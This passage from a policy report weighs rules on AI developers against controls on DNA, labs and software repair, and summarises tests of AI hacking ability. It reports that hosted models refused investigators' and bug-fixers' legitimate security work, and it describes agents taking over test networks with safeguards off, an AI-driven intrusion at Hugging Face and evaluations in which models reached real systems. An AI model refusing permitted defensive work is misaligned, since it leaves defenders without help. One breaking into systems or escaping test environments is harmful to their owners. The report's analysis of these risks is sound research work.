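Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the letter, as did David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on protein design. *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026) also reports support from executives at Microsoft and Anthropic. The letter describes the evidence on present AI risks as "genuinely mixed" and bases its case partly on concerns that predate AI, so people who disagree about AI could sign it.

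Some signatories also had little to lose by agreeing, because a law on DNA suppliers would cost AI companies almost nothing and might reduce the pressure for rules on their own products. The chief executives of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Their signatures are better evidence that the plan is practical, because their companies would have to carry it out. They have an interest too, since a common rule would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

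### Laboratories, chemicals and software repair

A customer can also pay someone else to do the experiment. Contract research organisations do laboratory work for clients, and cloud laboratories have robots follow instructions that clients send online. Either could check who the client is and what the experiment would produce, much as a DNA supplier does. These checks are less developed than synthesis screening. The Belfer Center recommends biosafety requirements for all laboratories, including cloud laboratories, with stricter rules where the risk is higher. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) announced in November that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, was only then starting a programme on contract and automated laboratories.

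Sudarshan and Hersman at GovAI, an AI policy research group, focus on laboratory accidents. AI will probably bring more people into advanced biology and let them attempt more experiments, so the number of accidents could rise even if each experiment stays as safe as before. They are particularly concerned about small laboratories and hobbyists who mean no harm but work at the edge of the usual safety rules. Good safety practice also makes misuse harder, because a laboratory that tracks its dangerous materials and trains everyone who handles them is more likely to notice a theft.

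Sudarshan and Hersman propose safety certificates for users of high-risk models and a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, investors and funders would consider a laboratory's safety standards before insuring or funding it. Laboratories in which AI plans and runs the experiments would need physical containment and fixed conditions under which work stops until a person has reviewed it. Sudarshan and Hersman regard these proposals as a foundation for measures against deliberate attacks and don't claim that they could replace such measures.

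Laboratory rules restrict research more than checks on DNA orders do. When the US government issued new rules in 2026 for federally funded work on dangerous pathogens, even some scientists who favoured tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would confuse researchers about which studies the government would support (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Limits on biological data could also hinder research. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a plan from the research organisation RAND that includes restricting access to the data most open to misuse. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants legitimate scientists to keep their access, but someone would have to decide who qualifies. The claim that downstream controls leave research free is therefore true mainly in comparison with limits on the AI models themselves.

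The Chemical Weapons Convention, which predates all of these proposals, requires declarations and inspections for listed chemicals, though many member states still lack some of the national laws needed to enforce it. Kapoor and Narayanan would add closer tracking of dangerous materials and the use of AI to assess the risks of new compounds. A supplier can usually learn less from a chemical order than from a DNA order. Chlorine, for example, has so many ordinary uses that its supplier has to rely almost entirely on knowing the customer.

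For hacking, the equivalent of a control on materials is fixing flaws faster. An attack on a known flaw fails if the computer's owner has already installed the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the first internet worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine, did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by improving their operating systems, installing fixes sooner and starting to pay bug bounties, rewards for people who report a flaw to the developer. Governments did not restrict computers. Both attackers and defenders have for years had programs that search for flaws automatically, and defenders gained a great deal from them because they know their own systems better.

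Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which often cannot afford it. That requires money and staff more than new prohibitions. Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, reports on a narrower effort, a bill that members of both parties introduced in September. It would direct the main US civilian cybersecurity agency to help protect biotechnology companies and genetic data.

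### Partial coverage

IFP argues that screening DNA orders can deter attackers even if some suppliers don't do it. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, but wouldn't know which suppliers check orders and report suspicious customers. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars in American cities. Car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

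The comparison makes screening look somewhat more effective than it is. A professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a person planning a single attack makes far fewer purchases. In IFP's own model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, with 90 per cent able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those recognised a given order, a supplier chosen at random would catch it 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time. More than a quarter of such orders would get through, so the plan depends on deterrence and on records that help investigators afterwards.

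The target is harder to reach because suppliers are spread across many countries. By IFP's count, China has 33 per cent of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, the United States 25 per cent and the European Union 11 per cent. Laws in the United States and the EU would cover only 36 per cent, even if every supplier there obeyed. Adding China would bring the total to 69 per cent, still short of the target unless suppliers elsewhere also screened. IFP hopes they will, as some already do voluntarily. It also warns against publishing the names of suppliers that screen, since attackers could use the list to avoid them. The November policy, however, requires such a list so that grantees know where they may buy.

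Supporters of screening admit that technical progress may weaken it. Monrad and colleagues, whose team wrote the IFP guide, say they have already changed their plans because of new laboratory methods and more capable AI agents. They are working on stronger screening software and better protection for benchtop machines, but accept that they may one day have to give screening a lower priority. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents Google DeepMind's trial watermark for AI-designed proteins as a further aid to DNA suppliers. The watermark helps only if the design tool adds it, and users can alter an open-weight tool to leave it out.

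Screening may still be worth its cost despite these gaps. A British analysis that IFP cites estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply annual costs of roughly £60 million and benefits of £210 million. Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If the analysts overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than 3.5, screening would cost more than it saved. But £60 million a year is a small sum to risk, and screening would not keep any AI model from the public.

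### State programmes and hacking

Customer checks by DNA companies will not stop a state weapons programme, because a government with its own laboratories can make the DNA itself. Kapoor and Narayanan expect well-funded states to match the best AI models within months, so rules on AI developers may not stop one either. The Belfer Center recommends reducing what a state could gain from an attack by monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, improving the methods that trace an engineered organism to its makers, and keeping factories ready to produce tests and vaccines. A government has less reason to attack if it expects to be identified and the outbreak to be contained.

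Early detection and vaccines would help against any outbreak, including a natural one, but they take years to put in place. Poorer countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine. IFP therefore describes screening as a way to gain time until better defences exist.

Hacking fits this view least well. A finished attack program needs no factory, and copying it takes almost no effort, so there are few steps between designing an attack and carrying it out. The main defence left is repair, and defenders have to fix every vulnerable computer because an attacker needs only one that its owner neglected. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change will not be smooth by default and that poorly defended institutions will be at real risk. They also accept that limiting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. Because open-weight models are only months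 behind those models, they think governments should spend those months on repairs.

This brings them closer to Amodei than their general argument suggests. They rank pre-release testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures because it could give defenders time to prepare. They still disagree with him, largely about what governments can manage. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all of this. The November screening policy came 15 months after its deadline, and NIST's part in it still depends on funds that Congress may not provide.

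## The case against new rules for AI

Binding rules on developers and compulsory DNA screening would both require new legislation. Opponents of new rules for AI think governments mostly have the laws they need, since hacking, poisoning and spreading disease are already crimes. They want the state to catch the people who commit these crimes, help likely victims defend themselves, and impose no special duties on AI developers until someone shows that their products add a danger existing law can't handle. Few opponents claim that AI is harmless, but they argue that the benefits of new rules are uncertain, while the burden would fall immediately on companies, security staff and researchers who have done nothing wrong.

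### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test of marginal risk for open-weight models. The group of 25 included Narayanan, so two leading advocates of resilience helped to write it. Anyone who thinks that open models make some kind of misuse worse should:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
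2. describe how large the risk already is without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the risk that open models add;
5. consider how easily society could defend against that addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study could still be right, but it did not show that open models had increased the risk. They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the added risk low for automated vulnerability searches, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

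In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found four published biorisk studies in which people played attackers with a language model's help. One had no comparison group. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave few details. All four concerned information and planning, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that linked better information to the later steps of making and releasing a pathogen. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk but did not rule out that later ones might.

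Small trials can easily miss a real effect. In the earlier hypothetical trial of 200 students, 15 successes against 10 gave an uplift of 1.5, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. The 2024 studies are better evidence against a very large uplift than against a modest one. Several of Peppin's co-authors also worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in the paper's conclusions.

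The 2024 judgement on hacking is now out of date. It assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) considers models very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and thinks the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. He mentions an Anthropic model that found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and notes that researchers have demonstrated similar abilities in open-weight models.

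Rescorla is less sure about weapons. How much AI helps attackers there depends on whether a lack of knowledge is what holds them back and whether a model can supply that knowledge. For chemical and biological weapons, laboratory technique is part of the difficulty, and he cites some evidence that models can answer questions about it better than experts.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools. Regulators therefore still can't get a clear answer from these comparisons. A comparison made at release can also become outdated, since users may later train the model to drop its protections.

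*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, bases its case for delaying new AI rules on "option value", the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Governments would apply existing laws on fraud and product safety while they gathered evidence, and would avoid regulatory costs that they could not later reverse. But releasing an open-weight model is harder to reverse than passing a bad law, because nobody can recall the model and a legislature can repeal the law, even if slowly. Option value therefore supports delaying a release of doubtful safety at least as much as it supports delaying a rule.

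### Crimes and liability

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) compares AI models to software, publishing and speech. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication and does not make authors ask permission first. Castro wants the same approach for AI. He also doubts that officials could keep up, since models take months to develop, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

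Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline AI developers. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they fear superintelligence, they can agree not to build it. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". His advice is hard to follow, however, because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

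The comparison with speech works well for a chatbot that explains something but badly for a coding agent that breaks into a network. Courts can also award a libelled person damages and a correction, but they cannot undo an epidemic. Liability is further limited by what a company can pay. "Existing law" is also changing. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims of defective software will not need to prove negligence. European courts will have to decide whether a model that helped a criminal was defective. Sacks's preferred remedy may therefore place a considerable burden on developers even without a licensing system.

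### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by securing rules that keep competitors out. Sacks made this charge against the testing and supervision in Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026, saying, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

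Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. These numbers are invented, but the effect is familiar from other industries. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes the same point about approval before release, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require.

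The usual remedy is a threshold, such as the one in Amodei's June proposal, which was based on training computation and meant that most startups would never have to apply. But a threshold high enough to spare startups may also exempt some of the smaller models that, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long worried safety advocates, especially those that users can download and strip of protections.

Sacks earlier accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, called the attack perplexing. In July Sacks extended the charge to the leading closed labs, claiming that they wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Within a week OpenAI had joined an industry letter supporting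 open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) lists Google among the other late signatories and names Anthropic as the notable absentee. Amodei has called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques behind Chinese open models but has not supported a blanket ban.

People who want regulation worry about capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can also capture government by keeping rules away. In a study of how large AI companies influence policy, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the narratives most often used to justify capture. Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Anthropic might profit from independent testing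 that also prevents attacks, and investors in startups might profit if there is no such testing.

A government can use an approval system to retaliate against a company. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if officials could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears the same kind of retaliation and thinks it is already beginning. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models, then used export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable for weeks. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. Cato objects that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

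Although Cato opposes vetting, it considers this informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing, which at least involves published reasons and appeals. It asks Congress for a narrow law limited to significant risks. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, also criticises the ad hoc system but wants mandatory vetting, as the United States has for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. He adds that the federal centre which tests AI models has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess them systematically. Cato and Sexton disagree about how much power the state should have, but both would replace official discretion with a statute.

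### Costs to defenders and researchers

Restrictions on AI can hinder the people they are supposed to protect. The clearest case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

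Sacks argued from such cases that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". He cited Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, which had reportedly fixed 15 critical bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. That figure comes from one developer, not from a controlled comparison.

Filters also obstruct researchers. Kapoor and colleagues describe scientists who needed a model without filters to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech. Biologists who study how a virus infects cells ask some of the questions that a would-be attacker might ask, so a strict filter will sometimes stop a vaccine project.

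Hugging Face did not want its experience used as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. This is good advice for a technology company, but a small hospital may have neither the computers nor the staff to run one. The providers blocked the requests under their own policies, not because a law required it. A badly written law could make developers refuse more requests for fear of fines, while a better one could require them to give verified security staff and scientists a way to get their requests answered.

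Rescorla thinks it impractical to keep skilled attackers from misusing AI, because capable open-weight models already exist and criminals will ignore limits on their use. He would focus instead on weapons materials and on fixing critical software. He does find safeguards on hosted models modestly effective. They may still stop novices, whom supporters of binding rules worry about most, at least until open models become as easy to use as hosted ones.

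### Open weights and the power of a few companies

OpenAI and more than 270 other companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), by 3 August. The signatories cite lower costs, control over data, and the danger of depending on a few closed models, since one breach or hidden defect could affect everyone who relied on them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta makes the political version of this argument in a post summarised in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He presents widely available AI as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments.

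Kapoor and colleagues had listed many of these benefits in 2024, with more reservations. Outside researchers can examine an open model's weights, but to answer some questions they also need its training data, which developers often withhold. Open models may increase competition among companies that build applications but do little to increase it among the few that supply chips and computing. Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, signed the letter and would gain customers if open models were used more.

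The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find and fix weaknesses. The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. Web server owners become safer by installing a version that volunteers have repaired, but an attacker can keep using an old open-weight model after researchers improve its safeguards.

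### Foreign competition

Koonin makes the longest argument that restraint would fail internationally. A former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, separates the use of AI, which he thinks a country can regulate, from the development of more capable systems, which he thinks no country can control alone. He gives three reasons:

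- **Verification.** Inspectors can look for uranium plants and, to some extent, for orders of dangerous DNA. Koonin sees nothing comparable for AI, because a company training a language model on rented computers looks much like one forecasting the weather.
- **Self-interest.** States tend to break agreements once compliance becomes expensive, and AI brings military power as well as wealth. Open societies would keep their promises visibly, while authoritarian rivals could cheat in private.
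- **Benefits.** Giving up nuclear weapons cost most countries little in daily life. Slowing AI could mean slower drug discovery and worse diagnoses, so voters would not tolerate it for long.

Rules that slow only Western developers are therefore, in his phrase, "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in two cybersecurity evaluations, just as the White House was delaying American releases. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, then reached frontier-level performance.

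Koonin overstates how easily developers can hide. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, but the most capable models need specialised hardware and, by Rescorla's estimate, cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Governments can count the chips and data centres involved, and Amodei's proposed export controls depend on this. Koonin's argument is also stronger against a long pause than against tests that delay a release by a few weeks. Some executives and investors told Axios they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

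Koonin supports some new rules. He would require American frontier developers to keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share those records with a government body that could demand changes. He supports international screening of DNA orders and suggests narrow agreements against using AI to design biological or chemical weapons. He also warns that AI is weakening existing checks on biological weapons. But he rejects requiring approval before release, as well as any claim that domestic rules can control development worldwide.

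### The disputed questions

Much of the remaining disagreement among supporters of developer rules, supporters of controls on materials and opponents of new rules concerns five questions of fact:

- **Does AI add much to what hackers can do?** If it mainly repeats what existing tools offer, duties on developers would burden millions of programmers for little gain. If it lets novices do an expert's work, the number of capable attackers could rise faster than police can catch them.
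- **Does it give defenders more than attackers?** If defenders gain more, early and wide release makes everyone safer. If attackers gain more for a year or two, even a short delay has value, provided that owners use it to repair their systems.
- **Does it help people make weapons, or only plan them?** Help with planning leaves an attacker dependent on materials and laboratory skill, where other controls can work. Help with the laboratory work itself would remove one of those barriers and strengthen the case for restricting the model.
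- **Do safeguards hold?** A law that requires filters achieves little if users can talk their way past them or switch to an equally good open-weight model. It would still inconvenience honest users.
- **Is present law enough?** The answer depends on how many attackers would ignore the threat of prison, and on how likely an attack is to cause losses that no company could cover.

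## What tests show about AI attacking and repairing software

Experiments can partly answer two of the disputed questions, whether AI adds much to what hackers can do and whether it helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers give a model a task on computers they control and count how often it succeeds. In April 2026 the best model took over a small, weakly defended practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. By November a newer model took over a much better protected network in every attempt, at a median cost of $168. Both networks were in some respects easier targets than a well-run company's, and the tests measured what AI does alone, not how much it helps a person.

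### How researchers measure hacking skill

The simplest test is a puzzle contest called capture the flag. Someone hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or computer, and the contestant has to break in and retrieve it. Grading is easy because the contestant either returns the right text or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of these puzzles ranging from non-expert to expert level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert-level puzzles 73 per cent of the time.

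Puzzle scores can overstate a model's ability. Many well-known flaws have published solutions, which the model may have seen in training or may find online. Planted flaws are also easier to find than unknown ones. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by Booz Allen, an American consultancy, reported in September 2026. Every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large library of working software.

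Newer models do better on real targets. Irregular, a security company, gives models objectives on real software and hardware and sorts the challenges by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges and 17 per cent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

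Puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many computers. Researchers therefore also build simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and let a model work through one by itself. Long chains of steps are hard to finish. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, it would complete the whole chain in about 3 per cent of its attempts (0.90³²). At 96 per cent per step it would finish 27 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one, but the same effect can make a modest gain in reliability look like a sudden leap in hacking ability.

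Only a comparison of people with and without AI, like the hypothetical trial of 200 students, measures uplift directly, and few such trials exist for hacking. Tests of AI working alone are still relevant to novices, because an agent that can do an expert's work can do it for a novice. But these tests can't show how many novices would get an unrestricted copy, choose a worthwhile target and escape arrest.

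### The UK institute's network tests

AISI's smaller practice network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from the first look around to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might get further.

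AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network before reaching the industrial part. A later version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

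OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a developer can't avoid them just by leaving hacking out of training, and a coding agent good enough to sell will probably also be good at hacking.

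In August, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind on The Last Ones. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. AISI warned that the comparison did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

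By then AISI was preparing harder networks. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI had planted a route for models to find in The Last Ones, but in Zero Energy they had to discover an unintended weakness.

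AISI announced the outcome on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 11 of 12, and an unrelated fault cut the other short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to succeed, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

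Succeeding in all 12 runs doesn't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do the same about once in 20 such tests. But even that rate would be far above anything AISI saw in April on an easier network. AISI also reported that both Astra models had done original research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its networks before. Booz Allen's zeros from September are therefore a doubtful guide to what the newest models can do given many hours to work.

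Some newspapers compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would require skilled people to attack Zero Energy under the same conditions.

### What the test conditions mean for real networks

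AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. They show what the models could do for someone who got around the safeguards, stole the weights or had permission to work without restrictions. If open-weight models stayed seven months behind, people could download one that matched this performance by about the middle of 2027 and remove any safeguards themselves. That date is a guess based on a single lag measured on an easier network.

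Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff to watch for intruders and respond. The test therefore can't show whether either model would escape notice, keep its access or do serious damage on a live network. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours, so a bank with a security team on duty overnight would have many chances to spot it and shut it out. A school or small clinic may have nobody checking its alarms over a weekend. In that respect, schools and small clinics resemble the practice network more than a bank does, and advocates of resilience say they most need help.

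A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders already inside the network. The results are therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. This makes the achievement smaller, though perhaps not by much, because getting in may often be easy. When evaluations at several companies went wrong over the summer and let models reach real systems, in most cases the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

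The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would take longer to explore but would contain more mistakes to exploit. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass shows only that a model can do at least this much.

The cost of an attempt affects how many attacks someone can afford. If every attempt cost $168 and active defenders reduced the success rate from 100% to 1 in 20, the cost of a success would rise from $168 to $3,360 on average, which most criminal groups could still pay. This leaves out the risk that a failed attempt leads the police to the attacker, but someone in a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes may not care. Cost alone would therefore limit attacks less than it did when each one took skilled people days of work.

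### From test scores to expected damage

A government that wants to set a limit on risk needs to know what a higher score means in damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to work this out for nine kinds of attack. Their method extends the expected-harm sum by splitting the number of attempts in two:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

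The chance of success depends on a series of steps, which Murray and colleagues took from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American organisation MITRE. They first estimated all four numbers for a world with little or no AI, using reports on past attacks and specialists' judgement. They then chose two existing benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure AI's ability. Estimators gave a range for how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could do benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a random value from every range and combined the values, producing a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

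An invented example shows why the method considers all four numbers together. Without AI, 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $2 million of damage per success:

50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million

With AI, there are 60 groups making 5 attempts each, succeeding 8 per cent of the time and doing $2.2 million of damage:

60 × 5 × 0.08 × $2.2 million = $52.8 million

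Total damage rises to 2.64 times its former level, although no single factor rises by more than 60 per cent. A study that measured only the chance of success would have found a 1.6-fold increase.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time raised damage above the no-AI level in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further when they assumed an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse, and none of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase. The results therefore give some support to both fears that divide analysts, more attackers and worse attacks, and a rule aimed only at novices would miss part of the added damage.

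These findings rest heavily on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in two rounds, with a discussion in between, but for only one of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, and one human specialist checked the models' answers for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans about chances of success, but less about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift. The humans also disagreed widely with each other about these quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder.

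Errors in the four numbers multiply, as in the simpler calculation. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and say they published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. The estimates also date from 2025. Updating them would require harder benchmarks, because once models can do every task in a test, its score can't reflect any further increase in danger.

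### Attacking and repairing the same flaws

The AI models that can help attackers break into software can also help its owners find their own mistakes. During a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems, one of them previously unknown. This shows that defenders gain from AI, but to learn whether they gain more than attackers, researchers have to test AI on both attacking and repairing the same flaws.

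In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, published in October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested how well AI systems could attack and repair software. They began with 209 publicly known flaws in the way programs handle memory. Each AI system had to produce a working attack on the flaw and, separately, a repair that stopped it, with the same diagnostic information for both tasks. Programs with preset rules, not another AI, graded the results.

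| AI system | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repairs minus attacks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 of 209 | 178 of 209 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 of 209 | 120 of 209 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 of 209 | 175 of 209 | +6.7 |

Two of the three systems were clearly better at attacking than at repairing. The third seemed better at repairing, but the difference was small enough to be chance. With the same software around both models, GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only 3 more successful repairs. If other new models also improve more at attacking than at repairing, progress will favour attackers, but a single pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

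Heldt and colleagues then used five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions, including some flaws they had reported privately that were still unfixed. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Whether the seven systems did better at attack or repair depended a great deal on the kind of flaw. On average, they scored higher for repair in the two environments based on flaws in cryptography and higher for attack in the other three. In one of those three, attacks averaged 0.60 and repairs 0.08. In the other two, no system scored anything for a repair.

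Whether AI was better at attack or repair also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, and Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, averaged 0.52 and 0.13. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better at repair, averaging 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair. A government that assessed only one of these systems could conclude that AI favours attackers or that it favours defenders, depending on which one it chose.

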